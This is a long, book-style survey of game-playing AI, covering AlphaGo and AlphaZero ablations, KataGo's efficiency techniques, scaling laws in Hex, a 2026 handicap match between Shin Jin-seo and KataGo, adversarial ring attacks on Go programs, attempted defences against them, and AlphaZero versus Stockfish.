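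The most direct test of whether learning from search helps compared expert iteration with the kind of self-play training that the original AlphaGo had used. Both methods started from the same network and were run five times. Expert iteration learned faster and reached a higher level, and its results varied little between runs. Anthony and colleagues attribute this stability to the search, which considers several replies to each move, so the network does not adapt too closely to one opponent. Because the networks were identical, this is good evidence that learning from search helps. But it comes from one game on a small board, and AlphaGo Zero's training used about 100,000 times as much computation.

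### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that can also learn chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the two differ. AlphaZero's network predicts the expected result instead of the chance of winning, to allow for draws. DeepMind also dropped the 55% test, so self-play always uses the latest network. Anthony and colleagues had also found such tests unnecessary in Hex.

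The third change was to stop using the symmetry of the Go board. AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight rotations and reflections of each position and picked one at random whenever the search evaluated a position. AlphaZero does neither, because chess and shogi positions don't have this symmetry.

For Go, AlphaZero trained for 34 hours and played 21 million games, with 800 visits per move. It used 5,000 TPUs to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. After eight hours, it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. It won 60 of 100 games against the AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, remarks on this narrow lead because AlphaZero didn't use the board's symmetry. But AlphaZero had played more than four times as many training games as its opponent, so the match doesn't show that using symmetry was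 worthless. DeepMind did not report a match against the stronger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days.

Silver and colleagues also suggest that MCTS still suited a program that no longer used playouts because it handles a neural network's errors better than minimax does. A network's evaluation of a position is sometimes badly wrong. Minimax carries the largest errors up the tree, as Bouzy and Helmstetter had suspected it did with their playout averages. MCTS averages the evaluations of many positions, so the errors tend to cancel out.

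### What the programs still had to be given

Each version needed less knowledge of Go than the one before. AlphaGo already left out RAVE, the shortcut that most earlier MCTS programs relied on, because RAVE added no benefit once a policy network supplied the priors.

| | AlphaGo, 2015–16 | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | yes | yes, to start with | no | no |
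| Hand-made inputs, such as ladders | yes | yes | no | no |
| Fast playouts with hand-made patterns | yes | yes | no | no |
| Symmetry of the board | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Exact rules and scoring | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Earlier playout programs needed a rule against filling one's own eyes so that their games would end. AlphaGo Zero had no such rule and had to learn from its losses that filling one's own eye is usually a terrible move.

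The rules determined which moves were legal and gave the program a perfect simulator. It could compute exactly what the board would look like after any sequence of moves. The search did this more than a thousand times for each move in training, and if the simulator had been imperfect, small errors could have added up over a long sequence.

A program that has just started learning can't reliably agree with its opponent on which stones are dead. To make the result of every game clear, DeepMind used Tromp–Taylor scoring, a precise version of the rules that counts the board exactly as it stands. It also ended any game that reached 722 moves.

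The network's design also built in some knowledge. Its convolutional layers fit a game whose rules are the same at every point and depend on which stones are next to each other. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that this makes Go unusually well suited to such networks, and that chess and shogi are less suited because they have pieces that move across the whole board. AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of noise added to the priors, which DeepMind scaled to the usual number of legal moves in each game.

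## Experiments that remove or scale one ingredient

AlphaGo combined two neural networks, playouts and a lot of hardware, and AlphaGo Zero then changed several of these at once. Nobody can tell from the matches against professionals which part made the difference, but experiments that change one part at a time can help show it.

### Taking AlphaGo apart

Silver and colleagues held a tournament between seven versions of AlphaGo and several older programs. Each version had 5 seconds per move on the same machine.

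| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2890 |
| yes | no | yes | 2416 |
| yes | yes | no | 2177 |
| no | yes | yes | 2077 |
| no | yes | no | 1655 |
| yes | no | no (no search) | 1517 |
| no | no | yes | 1457 |

Crazy Stone, the strongest of the older programs, had a rating of 1929. AlphaGo rated higher than that with any two of its three parts, but lower with only one.

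AlphaGo lost 813 points without the policy network, 713 without the playouts and 474 without the value network. The value network mattered least, which is surprising because programmers had long considered evaluation the main obstacle in Go. Playouts also evaluate positions, so each method partly made up for the loss of the other. With both the value network and the playouts removed, AlphaGo could not search at all and lost 1,373 points. Silver and colleagues think the two methods complement each other because the value network estimates how games between strong players would end, while the playouts give exact scores for games between weak players.

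However, the gain from adding a part depended on which other parts were present. Adding the policy network to the version with only playouts gained 959 points, but adding it to the version with only a value network gained 522. The versions without a policy network still took priors from a simpler policy based on small patterns of stones. The experiment therefore measures the network's gain over that simpler policy, and a search with no priors at all might have done much worse.

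Some head-to-head results don't fit the Elo ratings. The version with a value network and playouts was rated 560 points above the policy network playing alone, so it should have won about 96% of their games, but it won 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 67%). An Elo rating averages over many opponents, so it can be badly wrong about a particular pair.

A better component can make the whole program weaker. Silver and colleagues tested a larger policy network that averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. It won 69% of its games against AlphaGo's usual policy network without search, but only 5% with search, because each prediction took more than eleven times as long and left the program time to examine far fewer positions.

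The same paper shows that AlphaGo needed a fairly powerful machine but gained less from a very large one. At 2 seconds per move, its rating rose from 2181 with one GPU to 2738 with two and 2890 with eight. Increasing from eight GPUs to 280, with forty times as many CPUs, added only another 278 points. AlphaGo lost more than that when any one of its three parts was removed, so the extra hardware couldn't make up for a missing network.

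### Search, human games and network design in AlphaGo Zero

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues tested the finished network with and without search. With 5 seconds of search per move, the program was rated 5185. Without search, when it played the move to which the network gave the highest probability, it was rated 3055. On the same scale, the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui was rated 3144 and the one that beat Lee Sedol 3739. The network alone was therefore almost as strong as the version that beat Fan Hui, but it needed search to reach the level of a champion.

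A gap of 2,130 points implies that the weaker side would win about one game in 200,000. No match could measure that directly. The figure depends on results against programs of intermediate strength, so it is only a rough guide.

To test whether human games helped, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design on games from the Kiseido server. This network predicted 60.4% of the human moves, and it was better than the self-taught network at predicting both human moves and the winners of professional games. It also played better at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours of training.

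This is good evidence that a program can do without human games, though the comparison changed more than the source of the games. The server's collection held 160,000 games, while self-play produced millions. The human-trained network learned only which move a person had played, while the self-play network learned how the search had divided its visits among all the moves. A larger collection of better games might have narrowed the gap. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, reached a rating of 4858, but it also had different inputs and used playouts, so its rating doesn't isolate the effect of human games either.

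DeepMind ran a cleaner test of the network's design. The original AlphaGo used plain convolutional layers and separate networks for policy and value. AlphaGo Zero joined the two networks into one and used residual blocks, a design from image recognition in which each block adds its output to its input and so only has to learn a correction. DeepMind trained all four combinations of these choices on the same set of self-play games and ran each with the same search. Residual blocks added more than 600 Elo points, and joining the networks added about 600 more.

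Joining the networks made the move predictions slightly worse but the values more accurate. It also saved time, because the program ran one network per position instead of two. Silver and colleagues attribute more of the gain to the shared layers, which have to learn a description of the board that is useful for both tasks.

Together, the two changes added about 1,200 points, and the finished AlphaGo Zero rated 1,446 points above the version that beat Lee Sedol. Much of its lead may therefore have come from better network design, and less from learning without humans than the paper's title suggests. But all four networks learned from games that a trained AlphaGo Zero had played. If each had generated its own games, the differences could have been larger or smaller.

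### Rebuilding AlphaZero from the published description

DeepMind did not release its code or its trained networks, so other researchers had to rebuild the program to check the results. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) rebuilt it at Facebook in *ELF OpenGo*, using 2,000 GPUs to play about 20 million games in 16 days. Their prototype won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, who had unlimited time. The final network was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype. The method therefore worked without DeepMind's hardware or its unpublished settings, some of which Tian and colleagues had to find by experiment.

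Tian and colleagues also compared the training procedures of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, training a small network for 12 hours with each. The AlphaZero-trained network won 100 games to 0. AlphaZero's procedure doesn't wait for each new network to pass a test match, and they think it won because it used the hardware better.

If accurate values spread backwards from the end of the game during self-play, a program should learn the opening last. Tian and colleagues tested this by measuring how often the network agreed with the prototype's moves at various points in training. Agreement on moves 1 to 60 lagged slightly, while moves 61 to 120 improved at almost the same rate as moves 121 to 180. They suspect that the network quickly learns the easy positions from every stage of the game and spends the rest of its training on the hard ones.

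Ladders were among the hard cases. On a set of 100 ladder positions, the network's error rate rose and fell throughout training and never reached zero. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits helped, but the program still made mistakes.

The replication also showed how self-play ratings can mislead. Researchers often rate each new version by its results against the previous one and add up the gains. If version B beats A and version C beats B, the rating rises twice, even if C would lose to A. Comparing versions at shorter intervals also tends to raise the total. When Tian and colleagues matched all the versions against each other, they found that the program had weakened between 300,000 and 400,000 training steps, a decline that this kind of rating did not show.

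Tian and colleagues had a similar problem when measuring the value of search. Against an identical network with half as many visits, the program won 80% to 90% of its games as White but only 55% to 75% as Black, and its advantage as Black almost disappeared at the highest numbers of visits. Two copies of a network consider the same moves, so the one with more visits has already searched the lines the other is following. They therefore repeated the test with two different networks, and doubling the visits still gained about 200 points.

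### Where KataGo saved computation

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs. KataGo used about 1.4 GPU-years of computation, roughly a fiftieth of ELF's 74. With equal numbers of visits, it won 239 of 400 games against ELF's final network.

Wu repeated a training run of about two days, leaving out one technique each time, to see where the saving came from. In the table, a factor of 1.60 means the run without the technique took 1.60 times as much training to reach the same strength.

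| Technique | Specific to Go | Elo lost without it | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the amount of search | no | 87 | 1.37 |
| Forced visits, with pruned targets | no | 53 | 1.25 |
| Pooling information from the whole board | no | 176 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | no | 74 | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | yes | 190 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | yes | 161 | 1.55 |

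The first technique addresses a conflict between learning values, which takes many games because each game has only one result, and learning a policy, which takes long searches. KataGo at first used 600 visits on a random quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, and trained only on the positions with the long searches. This averages 225 visits per turn, so KataGo could play about 2.7 times as many games as it could with 600 visits on every turn, but with a third fewer policy examples overall.

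Forced visits help the program discover good moves that look bad at first. AlphaZero adds noise to the priors so that the search tries unusual moves, but it often drops such a move after one poor evaluation. KataGo gives every move it has tried at least √(2PN) visits, where P is the prior including the noise and N is the total number of visits. With a prior of 2% and 600 visits, the minimum is about five visits. Most of these moves are bad. To keep the network from learning to play them, KataGo subtracts the extra visits from the training target unless the search found that the move was good.

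Each convolutional layer passes information only a point or two across the board. KataGo computes averages and maximums over the whole board and feeds them back to every point. This pooling helps the network connect distant parts of the board, which is useful in ko fights, for example.

KataGo's network also predicts the opponent's next move, as Tian and Zhu's program did when learning from human games. KataGo never uses this prediction in play, but training on it gives the network more to learn from each position.

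Predicting who will own each point at the end, along with the final score, is the more important of the two Go-specific techniques. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership of the points shows which part of the board caused the loss, which the result alone doesn't. Schraudolph and his colleagues had found the same thing with a far smaller network in 1994. Wu thinks the principle extends beyond Go, so that whenever a result is the sum of smaller results, a network should learn to predict those as well.

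The other Go-specific technique combines inputs that ordinary code calculates, such as liberties, ladders and areas that are certainly safe, with two shortcuts for finishing games sooner. The inputs saved a good deal of training, although AlphaZero had shown that such inputs were unnecessary.

Multiplied together, the four general techniques reduce computation by a factor of about 3.6 and the two Go-specific ones by about 2.6, for a total of 9.1, which leaves a factor of more than five unexplained. Wu suspects that the two-day runs were too short to show the full savings, because several of the techniques became more useful as training went on, and that differences in software account for some of the rest. KataGo also began with a small network that took about a 24th as much computation per position as the final one, and Wu did not test how much this saved. Multiplying the factors assumes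 that the techniques work independently, and no run left out all six to test this.

### Search as a teacher and search as a player

AlphaGo Zero's raw network played well without search, but it had learned from games in which search chose every move. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of search during training from its effect during play. They tested MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns to predict the consequences of its moves instead of calculating them from the rules, on eight tasks, including Go on the 9 by 9 board, video games, a box-pushing puzzle and simulated robots. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained program and 100% is the score of the full version.

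| Where the program used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| To choose moves in training | 66.7% |
| To compute what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and in play after training | 100% |

On most tasks, search was far more useful in training than in play. The two exceptions were Go and a simulated double pendulum, where search in play made a large difference. Hamrick and colleagues also limited how far ahead the program could look during training. Even in Go, looking two moves ahead was enough to train a reasonably good network, although deeper search did better. Someone who had studied only Go would have overestimated how much most other problems need search in play.

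Another experiment showed how much the search depends on the policy. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with a search that tries all moves in order, without priors. On the tasks where they tried this, which did not include Go, this search did much worse than no search at all, even with a perfect simulator. The value estimates were apparently unreliable for moves the policy would rarely choose, since such moves seldom came up in training. A value network that works well inside AlphaGo may therefore fail with a different search.

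*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a more recent program trained without search for five months on seven GPUs. Its single network estimates the value of every possible move. Training adjusts the estimate for the move played to match the network's own estimate of the next position, seen from the other side. Those estimates start out random, and in three attempts the network ended up giving every move the same value. Liu and Wang then added an initial training stage in which the network learned from the final results of games, and the next three attempts all worked.

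QZero reached 5 dan on an online server without search, a rank Liu and Wang put at an Elo of 2,000 to 2,100. They call this comparable to AlphaGo without search, which they rate at about 2,200. But the AlphaGo paper rates the policy network without search at 1,517, and the versions it rates at around 2,200 all used search. The ratings also come from different groups of opponents. QZero does show that a program can become a strong amateur from self-play without ever searching. It was still improving when Liu and Wang tested it, so its limit is unknown.

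### Trading training for search

A program can play better by training more or by searching more during play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much of one replaces the other in Hex, where it was feasible to train about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. On the largest board, a program trained with ten times as much computation needed only about a fifteenth as much for search during play to be equally strong. Jones was surprised that search didn't take much less computation than training to get the same improvement. His explanation is that search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them. Even so, training takes vastly more computation than the search for a single move, so the exchange reduces total computation only if the program plays a great many games.

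The exchange also has limits, because with a fixed network the benefit of more search follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) presents a formula that predicted the later part of Jones's curve from the earlier part.

Strength rose steadily with training, with no sudden jump that might indicate a key insight. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in computation added about 500 Elo points, so a program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of their games. Jones notes that the odds are the same in a simple game where each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones well.

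Each extra row and column multiplied the training needed for perfect play by about seven. Going from 8 by 8 to 9 by 9 adds 17 points to the board. In the proofs for small Go boards, the work grew about tenfold for every two or three points, so at that rate 17 more points would multiply it by at least 100,000. The games are different, and Jones's programs only had to match a perfect opponent, without proving anything. But the contrast suggests why learning to play well could remain feasible on boards that nobody can hope to solve.

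Hex is simpler than Go, and Jones wondered whether such smooth progress was peculiar to it. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros later found similar curves in Connect Four and Pentago, and that strength also rose predictably with the size of the network. All of these are board games with exact rules and a clear winner. The curves also use Elo, which, as Jones points out, assumes that if player A beats B and B beats C, A will also tend to beat C. They describe how strength grows against opponents of the same kind, not how a program fares against someone looking for its weaknesses.

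## Handicap matches and adversarial opponents: how strong and how reliable Go programs are

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won two of three games against KataGo in Seoul, receiving a two-stone handicap in each. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, doesn't mention the handicap, but without it there would hardly have been a contest. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), people can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms.

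### Two stones for the best player in the world

KataGo gave Shin two stones and received only half a point of komi instead of the usual 7.5. The American Go teacher Nate Morse put the handicap at about one and a half free moves, worth roughly 18 points at the start of the game, in an August 2026 interview with Lantz in *go lives*.

| Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
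| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

The first two results are from 이's *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (2026) and 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026). The third is from 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

The time limits also favoured Shin. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during his turns. The second game lasted 4 hours and 50 minutes, but KataGo made about 145 moves in it, so it calculated for at most about 50 minutes. It ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090s (김, 2026, *신진서, 최강 바둑 AI '카타고'에 2연승…역전 우승*), which are consumer graphics cards from 2020.

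Shin's plan was to settle large areas early and leave KataGo little room to catch up. In the second game he chose the "flying dagger", a very long standard sequence that fills much of a corner. Morse thinks KataGo followed the sequence because the position was so complicated, whereas Shin had memorised the correct moves from studying with KataGo. In the third game both sides mostly took territory. Shin attacked at move 80, turned the top and centre into a large black area, and stayed ahead to the end. He said afterwards that it had been hard to give up his usual style and play defensively.

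In the first game, by contrast, KataGo's second stone was so unusual that Shin expected more moves designed to exploit him, as Morse recalls from Shin's interview. He played too cautiously, then overcompensated by starting a fight in the centre, and lost it.

### What three games can show

At the start of the third game, the computer estimated Shin's chance of winning at 99%, but that figure applies to a game between two equally strong programs. The Chinese company Tencent's program, FineArt, regularly gives professionals two stones in casual online games at a minute a move, and Morse says it wins about 90% of them. So a lead that would almost guarantee a win against an equal opponent is not enough for most professionals to beat FineArt.

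Shin would have won at least two out of three games about 3% of the time if his chance in each game had been only 10%, and about 22% of the time if it had been 30%. A 95% confidence interval for his chance per game runs from 9% to 99%, so the match is very weak evidence of who is the favourite at two stones. Go Magic says the handicap and extra time were intended to give both sides roughly equal chances, but 观察者网, citing the Korean agency Yonhap, reports that most Go experts would have counted a single win by Shin as a success.

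In the third game, Shin started about 18 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, so KataGo gained only about 7 points on him over 221 moves. It had gained about 14 in the second game. Morse called the third result "absolutely absurd" because people who beat FineArt with the same handicap normally win by about a point.

KataGo was not playing at full strength, however. It has a handicap mode, which developers trained on games between copies of the program with unequal amounts of search. In this mode, KataGo plays aggressive moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer wrongly. Morse says the organisers left the mode off, so KataGo played as if Shin would make the same replies it would. This fits Shin's observation that the program does not gamble when it is behind. The sponsors want to hold the match every year, and in 2027 they may turn on both the handicap mode and calculation during the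 opponent's turn.

In 2014, Crazy Stone needed four handicap stones to beat a 9-dan professional, while by 2026 the best human player needed about two to beat KataGo, a change of roughly six stones in twelve years. In 2026, KataGo was running on modest hardware and was set to play below full strength.

Morse also thinks that Shin calculated sequences better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage is in judging how good the resulting positions are. This is one teacher's opinion, but it is the reverse of what people used to expect from computers. If he is right, programs are now best at evaluation, which was long their main weakness.

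### Move 78

A Go program's estimate of its chance of winning is occasionally badly wrong. Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* reports that Lee Sedol lost three games in a row to AlphaGo in 2016 before winning the fourth. The turning point in that game was his 78th move, a stone wedged between two of AlphaGo's in the centre of the board. DeepMind put the probability of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000, the same as for AlphaGo's own move 37. Demis Hassabis wrote during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79, when its value network still gave it about a 70% chance of winning. The estimate did not fall sharply until around move 87.

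Such a low prior probably explains why AlphaGo's search was unprepared for Lee's move, but not why its estimate stayed wrong for another eight moves. Outsiders could not run AlphaGo, so they could not tell from a single game whether Lee had found a rare error or a general weakness. KataGo's networks are public, so researchers could play thousands of games against them.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

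In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, only to beat one fixed version of KataGo, the victim. The adversary had no access to the weights of the victim's network, but it could get the network's output for any position.

Training resembled AlphaZero's, with two main changes. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own turns. Its search also chose KataGo's replies by sampling moves from KataGo's policy network. Ordinary self-play search models the opponent as another copy of the program, but this search could look for moves that KataGo in particular answers badly.

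An adversary that always loses has little to learn from, so Wang and colleagues started theirs against early, weak versions of KataGo without search. Once it won often enough, they moved it on to later versions and then increased KataGo's search. KataGo's practice of predicting who will own each point also helped, because it let the adversary learn something even from lost games.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It held one corner and left a few dead stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo, playing without search, then passed, and the adversary passed too, ending the game. Under Tromp–Taylor scoring, the dead stones stayed on the board, so the empty points around them did not count as KataGo's territory. The adversary won 99.9% of its games this way after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo.

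This win is arguably a technicality, because human players would have removed the dead stones. Wang and colleagues therefore barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained a new adversary. This adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to scoring. This simplified position shows how the attack ends, with KataGo playing X.

```
.  O  O  O  O  O  O  O  .
O  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  O
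O  X  O  O  O  O  O  X  O
O  X  O  .  O  .  O  X  a
O  X  O  O  O  O  O  X  O
O  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  O
.  O  O  O  O  O  O  O  .
```

KataGo's twenty stones form a closed ring around a white group, which has two eyes and is alive. The ring has no eyes, and its last liberty is at a, so White plays there and captures all twenty stones. The adversary gets KataGo to form such a ring and then slowly surrounds it. KataGo could usually save the ring with a move or two, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late.

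This cyclic adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman. It won all 1,048 games against the version with the passing rule when KataGo did not search, and 1,007 of 1,052 when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The adversary used 600 visits per move, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Amateurs beat this adversary, though, and KataGo would easily beat those amateurs, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Elo ratings cannot represent such a cycle. Some researchers had argued that these cycles become rarer in games like Go as the players get stronger, which would make a program's average results a good guide to its worst ones.

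Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert player, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. Other programs besides KataGo are vulnerable too. The attack also works on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt, the program that wins most of its games against professionals at two stones. A separate team led by Timbers trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero, and the opponent won 65% of the games when the copy used 800 visits.

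### Three attempts at a defence

This weakness has been hard to fix, even though a person can explain the ring to a beginner in a few minutes and KataGo's developers knew exactly which positions it got wrong. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers had begun the simplest defence, which was to start some self-play games from positions taken from the attack. These made up 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games at first, and later a few tenths of a percent. KataGo then stopped losing to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues continued training that adversary against the improved KataGo, the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The extra training took only 8% of the computation spent on the improved KataGo. The retrained adversary used a slight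 variation of the old ring.

Another adversary found a different exploit, the "gift" attack. KataGo needlessly gave up two stones to capture one in return, but the superko rule forbade the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life. KataGo's network has an input marking the moves that superko forbids, and the exchange would have gained KataGo nothing even without that rule.

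In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo with 18% of its games played against the latest adversary, then retrained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With a modest amount of search, KataGo learned to beat every adversary it had met. But a new adversary, not used in the nine rounds, won 81% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits. Training this adversary took less than 5% as much computation as training KataGo. It too won by capturing a ring of stones, this time a long, narrow one.

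The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional layer passes information only between nearby points, so David Wu had suggested that the network might judge whether a group is alive by a local rule that fails on large groups. In a ring, for example, information passed from stone to stone returns to where it started, so a local rule could count the same support twice. Each layer of a vision transformer can combine information from anywhere on the board.

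Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer Go program from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it reaches the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. A retrained adversary still beat it 78% of the time. Even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games when the transformer used 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings of stones on boards as small as 11 by 11.

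| Defence | Adversary | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, KataGo of December 2023 | gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, KataGo of December 2023 | retrained, ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, KataGo of May 2024 | retrained, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | new, ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | new, ring | 4,096 | 4% |
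| Nine rounds | from the ninth round, ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | retrained, ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences brought most of the attackers' winning rates well below the original 97% and made attacks take more computation. Defending against a fixed attack took little computation. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took eighteen times as much computation as learning to stop them, so Tseng and colleagues think a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually be enough. But none of the three defences made a program as reliable as a person in these positions. Small changes to the stones inside the ring, which make no real difference to a human defender, were still enough to defeat a network that had trained on thousands of similar cases.

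### Why self-play might miss the ring

Because the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, the training method these programs share. Suppose a network wrongly rates a ring as safe. In self-play, both sides use that network. The ring's owner doesn't protect it, and the opponent doesn't surround it, since the network rates every step of the attack as a wasted move. The ring therefore survives most games, and the final results seem to confirm that it was safe. The noise that AlphaZero-style programs add to their priors occasionally produces an odd move, but the attack needs a long series of moves that the network rates as bad.

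The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Tseng and colleagues reached it mainly by ruling out the convolutional network, and they acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might not have the problem. Their results also count against a simple version of the explanation, in which the network only lacked examples of rings. The nine rounds of training should have supplied those examples, but the network learned to handle particular rings without learning what they have in common. This suggests a weakness in how neural networks generalise that self-play does not correct. Training each program against many different opponents would be a better test.

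Either way, the weakness is in judging whether a group is alive, the same task that defeated the hand-written programs. Through self-play, the networks learned to do this better than any human for the kinds of groups that come up in their own games, but they remained worse than an amateur at judging groups that form a ring. Professionals were trying to play good Go, so their matches against the programs had not revealed this weakness.

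### What more search can repair

Looking further ahead helps against some attacks, because the search eventually reaches the capture and exposes the mistake. The new adversary that beat the nine-round KataGo in 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and the gift attack also became less effective with more search.

Search helped far less against the original ring attack. KataGo still lost 72% of its games with 10 million visits per move, about 2,400 times the number at which Wang and colleagues estimate it is already much stronger than the best humans. Over eleven doublings of the visits, the adversary's advantage fell from about 600 Elo points to about 165, or 40 points per doubling. Doubling the visits had gained ELF OpenGo about 200 points against ordinary opponents.

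This is probably because the search uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. When those positions come before the capture, the network rates the ring as safe, and more visits only repeat the error, as more random playouts did in capturing races. By the time the search reaches the capture, it may be too late to save the ring.

### KataGo in 2026

Morse says the ring attack played no part in Shin's wins. He also says it no longer works against KataGo, because the developers kept training the program on the positions it misjudged. That is consistent with the results of Tseng and colleagues, who also found that KataGo resists attacks it has trained on. They beat it by training the adversary further, and the newest KataGo they attacked dates from May 2024. A person who tries the well-known ring today will probably fail, but we can't infer from that how a newly trained adversary would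 do.

Morse believes that many other weaknesses exist and that most are harder for people to understand. He considers them rather uninteresting because developers can train each one away and get a stronger program. That is reasonable for someone who uses KataGo to study Go, but the record is less reassuring for someone who has to rely on a program against an opponent free to look for its mistakes. KataGo's developers added the known attacks to its training in February 2024, and a new ring attack still won 56% of games against the version from that May.

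Morse also thinks KataGo is within one stone, about 14 points, of perfect play, because in games between strong programs neither side gains more than a fraction of a point at a time. He assumes the perfect player doesn't know KataGo's weaknesses. This condition matters because in 2022, two copies of KataGo could have misjudged a ring worth far more than 14 points in a game they both evaluated as close and nearly faultless.

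## Case reports from other games

The methods that beat the best Go players rely on several convenient features of the game. A program can compute the result of any move exactly, both players see the whole board, they move in turn, and a player chooses among a few hundred moves at most. Other games lack one or more of these features, so programmers have had to find out which parts of the methods still work.

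### Chess and shogi

Chess and shogi have all of these conveniences, but they suit AlphaGo's networks less well than Go does, partly because a pawn's legal moves depend on its position. Shogi players can also return captured pieces to the board as their own, and *Learning to Play* estimates that the game has about 10⁷¹ possible positions.

In December 2017 Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Against Elmo, the champion shogi program, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

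Chess programmers objected to the match conditions. Pineta's forum post *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)* quotes Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, who called the results "not particularly meaningful". Both programs had exactly one minute per move, which prevented Stockfish from spending longer on critical positions, an ability its developers had put a lot of work into. Stockfish also had only 1 GB of memory for storing positions it had already examined.

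DeepMind then played a much longer match under better conditions, reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). The match used the time limits of the main computer chess championship, three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move. According to ChessBase, Stockfish now had 32 GB of memory and tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6, so its lead was about 52 Elo points, down from 100 in the first match. The conditions that critics had objected to probably explain part of that drop, though longer games between strong programs also tend to produce more draws.

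AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a library of prepared openings. Chess for All Ages' *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019) quotes DeepMind's Matthew Lai as saying the team picked that library because Stockfish had generated it. AlphaZero also won with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time.

These matches leave little doubt that AlphaZero was stronger than the Stockfish of 2018. They are weaker evidence that its methods were better, because AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, which Stockfish could not use. In early 2020 the Stockfish team estimated that version 11, which still had a hand-written evaluation function, was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that lost the first match. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so nobody could arrange a rematch.

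### Why the best chess engines still use alpha-beta search

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers adopted one part of the new approach. They kept alpha-beta search but replaced the hand-written evaluation function with a small neural network called an NNUE, the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu had introduced this type of network in shogi in 2018, according to PrivacyTools' *Efficiently updatable neural network*. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the new version performed 93 Elo points better than the old one in a test of 60,000 fast games.

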